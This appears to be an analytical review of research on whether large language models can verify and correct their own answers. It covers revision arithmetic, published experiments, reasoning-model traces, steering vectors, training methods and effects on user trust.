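*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) divides self-correction into verification, critique generation and critique consideration. Suppose a shirt costs $20 after a 20% discount, and a model says the original price was $24. To correct this unaided, the model has to find that the answer is wrong (verification), explain that adding 20% to the sale price doesn't undo a discount taken off the original price (critique generation), and divide by 0.8 instead (critique consideration). A model may manage one of these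 without the others. It could reject $24 for a bad reason and still reach $25, or explain the mistake correctly and then repeat it.

### The arithmetic of a second attempt

Say a model answers a share p of questions correctly at first. When it revises, a wrong answer becomes right with probability r, and a right answer becomes wrong with probability b. Then:

second-pass accuracy = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r

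A model that answers 80% of questions correctly (p = 0.80), then repairs 20% of its wrong answers (r = 0.20) and spoils 5% of its right ones (b = 0.05), gains nothing from revision. Out of 100 questions, it repairs 4 of its 20 wrong answers and spoils 4 of its 80 right ones. A better model with p = 0.95 and the same r and b falls to an accuracy of 0.9025 + 0.01 = 0.9125, even though it is four times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

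Revision improves a model's accuracy only if r/b is greater than p/(1 − p), where r is the share of wrong answers it corrects, b is the share of right answers it spoils, and p is its accuracy before revision. This threshold is 4 for a model that starts at 80% and 19 for one that starts at 95%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus first answered 1,220 of 1,319 school arithmetic problems correctly. On revision it corrected 27% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 2.5% of its right ones, but ended up with four fewer right answers.

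A better model may also have a lower r, the share of its own errors that it corrects, because the questions it still gets wrong are the hard ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did.

### Early experiments with and without an answer key

In 2023, several researchers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on an answer key. The earlier researchers had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which meant that it never got the chance to spoil a right answer. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with and without the key:

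| Model and questions | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | Up to two revisions with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The gains with the answer key are less impressive than they look, because random guessing would also have raised GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions to about 88%. Each question has five options, so guessing among those not yet tried would have corrected half of the model's errors within two rounds.

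The accuracy losses without the answer key depended partly on the instruction. Huang and colleagues think asking a model to find problems with its answer may push it towards another option, which would help explain GPT-3.5's large drop in accuracy on common-sense questions. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo only to verify its arithmetic answers and explain, its accuracy went from 91.5% to 91.0%. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so a fall of four points means eight questions.

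Huang and colleagues found two more reasons to doubt the reported gains from self-correction. First, self-correction uses several responses per question, so a fair comparison needs a method that uses the same number without any criticism. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers to arithmetic problems, they reached 83.0% with nine responses, but a simple majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Second, in a writing task, the initial prompt had left out requirements that appeared in the request for feedback. When Huang and colleagues added those requirements to the initial prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after self-correction.

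Kambhampati's group turned to puzzles and plans, because a program can check every solution. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours a set of points so that no two connected points match. Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 problems of each kind, with up to 15 rounds for each problem:

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier says only "wrong" | Verifier names the first error | 15 fresh attempts, with verifier |
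|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Block stacking | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Disguised block stacking | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Checking its own answers lowered GPT-4's score on three of the four tasks, with the largest drop in graph colouring. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. A system with such a checker discards most of its correct answers and keeps trying until it runs out of rounds.

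GPT-4 made the opposite mistake with block-stacking plans. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, report that it approved 38 of 45 invalid plans. This figure exaggerates how poorly GPT-4 checked plans. They counted only the last plan for each problem, and the loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved one, so most of the invalid plans were counted because GPT-4 had approved them. When Stechly and colleagues had it judge 500 plans, it accepted 64 of the 345 invalid ones.

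GPT-4's descriptions of errors were often wrong too. In graph colouring, its criticisms cited connections that did not exist. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of criticism matters little, and that most of the gain comes from many guesses and a reliable verifier. Their results fit this conclusion on three of their tasks but not on ordinary block stacking, where naming the first error raised accuracy to 87%, compared with 60% for saying only that the answer was wrong and 68% for fresh attempts. GPT-4 could apparently use an accurate description of an error in a familiar kind of problem, even though it could not reliably produce one.

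A majority vote among 15 answers hardly helped on any of these tasks, although it had worked well for GPT-3.5 on arithmetic. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, whereas a system with a verifier, such as LLM-Modulo, needs the right answer to appear only once.

### People and models under the same conditions

None of these experiments shows how well people would have done. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had both people and models answer a question, then see it again with an earlier answer and decide whether to keep or change that answer. The earlier answer could be their own or someone else's, and neither group received hints, tools or information about whether it was right.

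There were three tasks:

- **Film reviews.** The reviser rated how positive each of 908 reviews was, from 1 to 10. The score is the average squared distance from the true rating, so lower is better.
- **Mathematics.** Each of 709 questions came with a chosen answer, which might be wrong. The reviser picked which of four explanations best matched that answer.
- **Time.** The reviser answered 250 questions about the order of events in their own words, and a language model judged whether each answer was right.

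These are the scores before and after revision:

| Reviser | Film reviews (error) | Mathematics | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
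| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |

The most informative comparison is between people and Claude on mathematics, because they started at almost the same accuracy. People gained five points and Claude lost about one. On the film reviews, people started with larger errors than any of the models, so they had more room to improve. People improved only slightly on the questions about time.

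Tao and colleagues also had each model answer the questions again from scratch, without seeing its earlier answer, and compared these new answers with the revised ones over ten runs. In mathematics, revised answers were no better than new ones, and Claude's were slightly worse. In the film task, all five models did worse when they revised. On the questions about time, Claude scored 54.8% when revising and 53.0% when answering from scratch. This gain is small but statistically significant in the paper's table of tests, although Tao and colleagues write in the text that no model gained significantly from revision.

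The wording of the second prompt probably made the results worse. The reviser had to agree or disagree with "another annotator", even when the earlier answer was its own. The experiment therefore tested how models judge an answer they aren't told is theirs as much as it tested self-criticism. When Tao and colleagues told models to change a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings, and their accuracy still fell, but by less.

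The researchers then had people and models revise one another's answers. People improved nearly every kind of answer, or did no net harm, even when they revised film ratings from models that had been more accurate than they were. Models generally made one another's film ratings worse but improved people's. In mathematics, only DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate model, improved answers from most sources. The models seem to have moved each answer towards the one they would have given themselves, which helps only when the reviser is better at the task than the person or model that answered first.

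The human sample was small and narrow, with about 10 to 15 workers per task, all English speakers in India with at least a high-school education. Four or five of them answered each question, and a few unusually careful workers could have affected the averages considerably. The result shows that some non-experts can improve their answers this way, but it does not establish how well people in general do so.

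The five main models date from 2024 and January 2025, and only DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model. In an appendix, Tao and colleagues repeat the mathematics task with two newer models. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. GPT-5-mini's change is small enough to be chance. These results make it less likely that the problem was confined to models from 2024, but they cover only one task, and GPT-5-mini had little room to improve.

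### Whether revision needs new information

Tao and colleagues attribute the models' failure to a general principle that revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer unless it brings in outside information. Their human results count against this principle, because people also received no outside information and improved on all three tasks.

The principle does not distinguish information from computation. Someone who multiplies 347 by 28 and gets 9,616 can check this by multiplying 350 by 28 and subtracting 84, which gives 9,716. The check reveals the mistake without adding any information, because the question already determined the answer. A second attempt can help if it does useful computation that the first did not.

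Tao and colleagues also report their results as "information gain". This measure is the change in accuracy or error converted to another scale, as they acknowledge, so it isn't separate evidence for the principle.

A more specific explanation may be the answer format, which required revisers to give their answer first and then a comment of one or two sentences. A model that wrote no reasoning trace therefore chose its second answer before writing any criticism, with hardly more computation than it had used for the first. People could think as long as they liked before filling in the form. The format can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 could write a trace and still did worse on two of the tasks.

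People may also have improved through practice on many similar questions. The comparison with fresh answers covers only the models, so nobody knows how much of the human gain came from reconsidering an earlier answer and how much from answering again.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a model will tend to make the same mistakes if its second attempt mostly repeats the computation behind its first.

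### Gains from prompts and scoring

Zhang's study of 29 open models shows that accuracy can rise substantially when models revise their answers without outside information. The tasks were yes-or-no reading questions, school arithmetic problems, and questions about whether a correlation supports a causal claim. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. But Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on arithmetic, correcting 381 wrong answers and changing 44 right ones to wrong, and Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on the causal questions.

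Llama's starting score is suspiciously low, since the much older GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% on the same problems in Huang and colleagues' tests. The first prompt or the scoring method may have lowered Llama's score, in which case revision partly gave it a chance to do the task properly.

In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) show how scoring alone can make a model appear to correct itself. Suppose a model works out that a shirt cost $25 but reaches its token limit before stating a final answer. The scoring program finds no answer and marks the question wrong. On the second attempt the model states $25, and the program counts a corrected error, although the model had already worked out the same answer the first time.

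Chen and colleagues separately analysed cases in which both the first and the revised answers were readable. Where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes of answer did. In a small test of two much larger models, revision changed accuracy by up to 27.5 percentage points, but net accuracy did not change on questions where both answers were readable. Zhang also counts unreadable answers as wrong. Such answers were rare in the two combinations for which Zhang could check complete records, but neither combination showed a gain from revision.

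The instruction also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same first answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Pressing the models to change their answers introduced more errors than it corrected.

Revising only some answers may work better than revising all of them. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.8% at first and 72.3% after revising every answer. The score rose to 86.0% when a separate program decided which answers to revise, using signs such as the model's confidence. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because the surviving records are not always enough to confirm that the program's training and test questions were separate. If the results are correct, the first attempt contains useful signs of error that go unused when the model is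 asked to revise everything.

### Checking by a different model

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared models that checked their own answers with models that checked other models' answers. They used 37 open models and nine tasks, including mathematics, sudoku and factual questions. The checker received a problem and a proposed answer, wrote a trace, and judged the answer correct or incorrect.

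The researchers measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the original ones. Suppose 60 of 100 original answers are right. If a checker accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, 73% of the 74 accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 percentage points. If it accepts 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones, 60% of the accepted answers are right, so checking has not improved accuracy.

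Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checks by models of the same family, and most from checks by models of another family, such as a Llama model checking a Qwen model. A model was more likely to accept another model's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. A model that makes a mistake because it has learned a wrong rule will probably use the same rule when it checks.

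Differences in strength may explain part of this. A strong model that checks answers from other model families is often judging weaker models, whose mistakes are more common and perhaps easier to spot. A fairer test would have equally accurate models check their own answers and each other's.

Lu and colleagues also found larger gains in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer usually requires knowing it already.

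### Which part fails

Researchers can separate the three parts by supplying one of them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, told models where the mistake in their reasoning was. Accuracy rose on all five tasks, although the models had struggled to find mistakes themselves. The researchers concluded that the models were weak at finding errors, not at correcting them. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating the first error in a student's solution even when they had a correct solution to compare it with.

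Tao and colleagues gave less help, telling models only whether their answers to the mathematics questions were right. Each question had four options, so choosing at random among the other three would correct a third of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41%, Claude 37% and GPT-4o 33%, while Mistral and Llama corrected only about 17%. The models kept their right answers at least 97% of the time, which accounted for much of the benefit. Telling a model that its answer is wrong evidently helps much less than telling it where the mistake is.

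The same paper argues that models can detect errors in mathematics, because they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. This is weak evidence, because a model that detects no errors can produce a similar ratio. A model that always answers 80 easy questions correctly and guesses at random among four options on 20 hard ones will get about 85 right. If it answers every question again, it will change 75% of its wrong answers and about 4% of its right ones, a ratio of 17. Its expected accuracy will stay the same, much as it did for the models in the experiment.

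Correcting an answer is harder when a task has many possible solutions. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3, to write new trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a published question. Other language models marked the questions. When a question failed, the model that wrote it had to explain the failure and try again.

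The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen, because the researchers kept every question that had already passed. Simply asking for another attempt worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice the models wrote for themselves, and somewhat less well than the third, a written explanation of the failure. When a new attempt failed, it had the same kind of fault as before 85% of the time, but some faults were so common that chance alone would have produced about 75%. In one striking case, OpenAI's o4-mini offered a well-known riddle about lily pads, claimed that it was not in the published test, and then offered it again.

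The experiments suggest that models checking their own work struggle most consistently with finding errors, and that changing right answers to wrong ones does as much damage as missing wrong answers. Models also describe errors unreliably, although few experiments measure this separately. They often correct their answers to logic and planning problems if someone else identifies the error. They are much less reliable at making corrections when told only that they failed, especially in open-ended writing.

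## Checking and correction in models trained to reason

Reasoning models often check their work without being told to. The best-known example comes from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone before releasing R1. In one trace, R1-Zero wrote "Wait" and proposed to re-evaluate its steps. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the developers considered this "aha moment" one of the most impressive things their models did.

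### What could settle the "aha moment" dispute

If the developers are right, the model suddenly realised something and changed course because of it. Each run of the network uses the vectors computed for earlier tokens, which Kambhampati and colleagues leave out when they object that the next run has only one more token to work from. If the vectors computed at "24" encode that the figure is wrong, that information can still be available when the network writes "Wait".

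A trace alone can't show whether there was such a signal. If "Wait" is a response to the mistake in the shirt problem, the model should write it much more often after $24 than after $25. There should also be an internal sign of the error before the word appears, and removing that sign should make the revision less likely. Most researchers have started with the weaker test of whether answers are better when a trace contains a revision.

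### Whether changing course improves the answer

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained small models with the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek had used. They collected over a million traces from different stages of training, and GPT-4o marked those in which the model abandoned one approach for another. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
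|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, sliding-block puzzles | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Across all three tasks, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered correctly in 2.6% of traces with a shift and 16.4% of traces without one. This comparison is misleading because more than 80% of the shifts came from the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

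The gap in mathematics is more informative, but it could also arise without shifts doing any harm. Models may change course more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from about 18 percentage points to 8. Even the remaining gap doesn't show that shifts do harm, since a model that could tell when an attempt was going badly would change course mostly in bad attempts.

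The researchers also used a stricter definition of an "aha moment". Earlier versions of the model must have nearly always failed the problem and rarely changed course while working on it, and the current version must be correct more often in traces where it changes course than in its traces overall. Only 1.8% of samples met this definition. But a model that had caught its own mistakes since early in training would never meet it, so the definition measures how suddenly the habit appears rather than how well it works.

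Their results for DeepSeek's released R1 are hard to use. The paper's text reports shifts in at most 0.25% of R1's traces on a set of mathematics problems, but its main table reports 4.96%. R1 also got only about half of those problems right, whereas *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports about 90% on the same set for a much smaller model trained on R1's output.

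In another experiment, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro prompted the change of course themselves by asking Qwen2.5 1.5B each question again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones, which was 23% of each group. Accuracy rose only because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, a model that started above 50% would have become less accurate.

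The researchers added the "Wait" themselves, so it could not have been a sign that the model had noticed a mistake. It still helped, probably by prompting the model to work further. A "Wait" that the model writes itself could help in the same way, even if the model has not detected a mistake.

### Revisions before the final answer

In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested eleven recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which the arrangement of words or characters suggests a phrase. For example, the letter I below the word "stand" means "I understand". Solvers often have to give up their first interpretation.

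The researchers compared the first answer proposed in each trace with the final one. The models corrected between 3.1% and 22.8% of their wrong first answers and replaced between 0% and 11.1% of their right ones with wrong ones. Accuracy rose for all eleven models, though only slightly for some. Qwen 3.8 Max had the second-largest gain, from 50.0% to 58.4%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 42.2% to 42.8%.

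Models trained to reason seem better at correcting themselves within a reasoning trace than models asked to revise finished answers. But the first idea in a trace may be only a guess, and replacing a guess is easier than finding a mistake in an answer the model has settled on.

Models often noticed a problem without fixing it. Depending on the model, 33% to 67% of the traces that explicitly noted a conflict between an answer and the clues contained no effective revision afterwards. Some models also found a better interpretation and then dropped it, as Doubao 2.1 Pro did with 653 of the 1,084 it found. In the earlier experiments on logic problems, models could often correct a mistake once someone had shown them where it was, but in these puzzles they also had trouble acting on what they had found.

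The detailed results depend on how one labels a trace. Guo and colleagues checked the labelling by comparing the judgments of GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Max, both also among the models tested. The visible traces of GPT-5.6 Sol averaged only 105 characters per puzzle, so they probably omit much of what the model did.

### Checks after the answer

Many traces continue with further checks after the model has reached an answer. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of these checks in R1 and in QwQ, another open reasoning model. R1's checks turned five wrong answers into right ones, but only by correcting their format. QwQ's checks corrected none of its wrong answers and made three right ones wrong.

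In most cases the check largely repeated the earlier working, but R1 occasionally did better. In one geometry problem, it wrote that part of a triangle was supposed to have an area of 288, although the coordinates gave the whole triangle an area of 81. It then wrote that the coordinates were only for drawing the figure, and started again without them. Chen and colleagues found that traces rarely identify an error and then avoid it in the next attempt, and that models often start again without identifying why the last attempt failed.

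They then tried to produce this richer kind of reflection. They took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut off the trace after that answer, and told the model to consider what had caused the failure, what else it could have done and how to change its strategy. With these instructions and some examples, the models corrected 43 of the 62 answers (69%).

This shows that the models were capable of solving most of the problems they had failed. It is weaker evidence for the value of reflection, because the researchers already knew that all 62 answers were wrong, so the models had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. A second attempt without reflection might also have corrected many of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the different kinds of reflection.

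They also report that the newer MiniMax-M2 checked itself more effectively, so the results for R1 and QwQ may not hold for later models.

### Why most checks only confirm

A model can also recheck an intermediate result long before it reaches an answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify the steps in mathematical traces from four open models. Reflective steps often made up around a third of the trace and were most common on the easier problem sets. About 85–95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

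That figure is weak evidence of how good the checks were. Suppose a trace has 100 intermediate results, 10 of them wrong, and the model checks them all. A perfect checker would confirm 90, while a useless one that approved everything would confirm 100. When most of the results are right, one should expect a high rate of confirmation. To judge the checks, one would also need to know how many mistakes they missed.

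Long and colleagues have better evidence that many rechecks are unnecessary. They built a collection of past rechecks, each labelled by whether it had corrected anything. When a model began a new recheck, their program looked up similar cases and, if those had seldom helped, inserted a short instruction to move on. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% without lowering accuracy, so the prevented checks were evidently of little use, though those the program allowed may have helped.

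### Planting a mistake in the trace

Researchers can study correction more closely if they know where the mistake is. For each problem, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 write the beginning of a trace with a mistake in an early calculation, then had a reasoning model continue it. They tested three smaller models trained on R1's output (which they call "R1 models") and Qwen3-4B.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. The largest R1 model continued from this error to get 10 eggs left and $20 in sales, and ended its trace there. In its reply to the user, it wrote that 3 + 4 = 7 and that 9 eggs were left, and gave the correct answer of $18.

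On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the R1 models recovered in this way in 55% to 78% of cases, but openly corrected the mistake within the trace in fewer than 6%. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models have a "hidden critique ability", meaning that they detect the error without any mention of it in the trace. Qwen3-4B, however, openly corrected 42.7% of the planted mistakes.

The researchers considered two other explanations. One was that the models had memorised the answers, since GSM8K is public. To test this, they had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new names and numbers. The other was that the models ignored the trace and solved the problem again. To test this, they hid the question while the model wrote its reply, or made the reply begin with "Based on my thinking above". These are the shares of GSM8K problems with a wrong trace and a right answer, including two further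 variations:

| Condition | R1 8B | R1 14B | R1 32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistake | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% | 20.1% |
| Rewritten problems | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% | 48.7% |
| Question hidden | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 12.1% |
| Reply must refer to the trace | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% | 12.2% |
| Trace ends right after the mistake | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% |
| "Wait" added after the mistake | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.3% | 3.0% |

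The results for the rewritten problems make memorised answers an unlikely explanation. The other controls are less convincing. With the question hidden, the trace about Janet still included 16 eggs, three for breakfast and four for muffins. The model could use those figures to add 3 and 4 again, and it did so in its reply. It didn't need to notice that the earlier sum was wrong, because any model that can add small numbers will tend to write 7 after "3 + 4 =".

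So the models may have taken figures from the trace and recalculated the rest. The result when the trace ended right after the mistake fits this explanation. The models recovered at least as often as before, although they had written no further text in which to detect the mistake. Phan and colleagues interpret the same result as stronger self-correction.

The last row mostly reflects a change in where the models corrected their errors. With "Wait" in the text, they more often fixed the sum within the trace, so fewer of their recoveries were silent. But in the problem about Janet, the largest R1 model wrote that the result didn't seem right, repeated the calculation with 6 eggs, got $20 again, and gave the right answer only in its reply to the user.

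### Why natural mistakes rarely disappear

When Phan and colleagues planted no mistakes in the traces, the models rarely recovered from a wrong one. On GSM8K, the smallest R1 model gave a right answer after a wrong trace in 1.9% of all problems, and the others did so in 0.5% or fewer. Most traces were right, so these percentages understate how often the models recovered when a trace was wrong. Among wrong traces only, the four models recovered in roughly 5% to 11% of cases, still far below the rate for planted mistakes.

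Phan and colleagues suggest that the models don't use their critique ability without a planted error. A simpler explanation is that planted errors differ from the models' own mistakes. The models would almost never write a planted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 themselves, so a fresh calculation nearly always fixes it. They are more inclined to repeat their own mistakes. For example, a model that has misunderstood a question will probably misunderstand it again when it writes the reply. The models' own mistakes also tend to occur on harder problems.

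If this is right, models are much worse at correcting themselves in ordinary use than their recovery from planted mistakes suggests. Researchers could test this by planting a model's own mistakes from other attempts at the same problem.

### Strengthening the "critique vector"

Phan and colleagues also looked for an internal state connected with recovery. For 1,000 problems, they recorded a model's activity while it wrote the right answer after a planted mistake, and again while it wrote the right answer after a correct trace. The average difference is what they call the critique vector:

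v = average of (h(recovered) − h(ordinary))

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The researchers then added a multiple of the vector, αv, to the model's activity on other tasks. A positive α should make the model more critical, and a negative α less critical.

Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with planted mistakes rose from 77% to nearly 90% with α = 1 and fell to slightly above 50% with α = −1. The vector also helped models find mistakes in solutions they were asked to examine. Overall accuracy rose by about 2 to 2.5 percentage points in all four models on one set of mathematical solutions, and by 1 to 7 points on a set of varied logic tasks.

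A greater tendency to object is unlikely to have produced these gains, because the models had to identify which step was wrong. In one task, the largest R1 model had to check the claim that 7 + 2 + 20 = 30. Normally it wrote "Wait", went through the sum again and accepted the claim. With the vector added, it also wrote "Wait" but found that the total was 29.

The vector's name may still be too strong. The two sets of recordings differ in whether the trace was right, so the vector could partly represent a faulty trace rather than the detection of a fault. The researchers tested this by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart and applying it to cases in which the model had failed to recover. The classifier labelled about two-thirds of these as recoveries, compared with nearly all the real recoveries, so it was responding partly to the faulty trace and partly to something that distinguishes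 success from failure.

That second component might also appear too late to explain the recovery. The recordings come from the answer, where a correct figure already conflicts with the wrong one in the trace. A state that reflects this conflict could be a result of the new calculation rather than its cause. Changing the vector affects whether models find mistakes, which is good evidence that it has some causal role, but this doesn't show that models normally use it to find their own. On ordinary mathematics problems, the gains were small and not entirely consistent.

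### Rewarding useful reflection

If reasoning models seldom correct their own mistakes, developers could reward them for doing so. Kumar and colleagues took this approach in 2024 with a method called SCoRe. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro accept that such work shows self-correction can be trained, but ask whether the models learn to reason better or mainly learn to write reflective language.

In *ScRPO*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) first trained models on mathematics problems in the usual way. They collected wrong answers to problems that each model got right between a third and two-thirds of the time. After every five rounds of training, they showed the model some of these problems with its wrong answers, told it that it had failed, and asked for an analysis followed by a corrected solution.

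The reward was 1 if the corrected solution was right and 0 otherwise. Training compared each reward with the average for several attempts at the same problem and adjusted only the probabilities of the tokens in the analysis. An analysis could therefore lead to a reward by explaining the mistake or just by containing a new solution.

These are the average scores on five sets of mathematics problems:

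| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.8% | 74.6% |
| Prompt to check its own answer | 59.2% | 74.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 62.5% | 76.4% |
| ScRPO | 64.8% | 77.8% |

Asking the models to check themselves hardly helped, as in most earlier experiments. ScRPO did better, but ordinary reinforcement learning also produced more than half of its gain. ScRPO's extra 2.3 and 1.4 points might reflect better self-correction or just better problem solving.

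During training, the share of wrong answers that the smaller model corrected rose from 8.4% to a peak of 19.0%, and the larger model's share rose from 15.2% to 31.9%. These rates are surprisingly low because the models had solved the same problems in at least a third of their independent attempts. They apparently did worse with their earlier mistake in the text than when they started afresh. The required format may have lowered the scores, but the wrong answer may also have led the models to repeat it.

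The method doesn't train models to discover that an answer is wrong, because the prompt always includes that information. A user who asks a new question usually can't provide it.

### When "it corrected itself" names a cause

In the shirt problem, "it corrected itself" explains why the model changed $24 to $25 if it did so because $24 was wrong. If the model would have written "Wait" and recalculated just as often after a correct figure, the word was a habit rather than a response to the mistake.

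A habit of recalculating can still catch mistakes. Someone who adds up every bill twice doesn't need to suspect an error, but does have to compare the two totals and find out which is right. A model that does the same has corrected itself in a causal sense, even if it had no reason to begin the check. If it just puts the second figure in its answer, regardless of the first, it has only calculated twice. That may be all that happened when R1 answered that Janet makes $18.

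The steering experiments come closest to showing a cause, because changing an internal state changed whether models found mistakes, but they used small open models and mostly simple problems. Outsiders usually can't alter the raw trace or internal activity of the leading commercial models. If one of these models writes "Wait, that's wrong" and then gives a better answer, a user can check that the answer is better but can't tell whether finding the mistake led the model to improve it.

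## Experiments on how human-like descriptions affect users' trust

Users may be more willing to believe an answer if the reasoning trace above it includes "Wait, that's wrong", whether or not the model detected a mistake. They might also trust an assistant more because an advertisement says that it "thinks", or because it chats like a person. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, but a result about advertisements is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning traces.

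The experiments also measure different things. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is a choice to act on its output. The concern is false trust, in which a user accepts a wrong answer because of how it is presented. Trust and reliance are not problems in themselves, since it is sensible to rely on a right answer.

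### What a persuasive display costs

Suppose a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and users accept 60% of both. The developers then add a display, such as a trace, that raises acceptance to 80%, again for right and wrong answers alike:

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 42 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 | 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 12 | 6 |
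| Correct judgments in total | 54 | 62 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 30% | 30% |

The display has caused six cases of false trust and has not helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Users still make more correct judgments than before, because most of the answers are right. The share of accepted answers that are wrong stays the same. A researcher who reported only one of the last two rows would miss the harm.

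With the display, users accept 14 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones, so they are worse off overall if accepting a wrong answer harms them over 2.3 times as much as accepting a right one helps them.

### How others describe the system

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people short descriptions of eight pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two legal advisers. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, had a human-like description and the other had a technical one. Participants chose the product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, the one they expected to give its users better output, or both.

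The human-like descriptions used verbs of thinking such as "know" and "decide", verbs that presented the product as an agent, biological metaphors such as "neurons", or verbs of communication. Participants showed little overall preference for products described this way. They chose the product with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices about their own use (51.0%, p = 0.14) and in 2,529 of 4,968 choices about output (50.9%). Assuming the choices about their own use were independent, the 95% confidence interval is 49.6% to 52.4%, which makes a large average effect unlikely.

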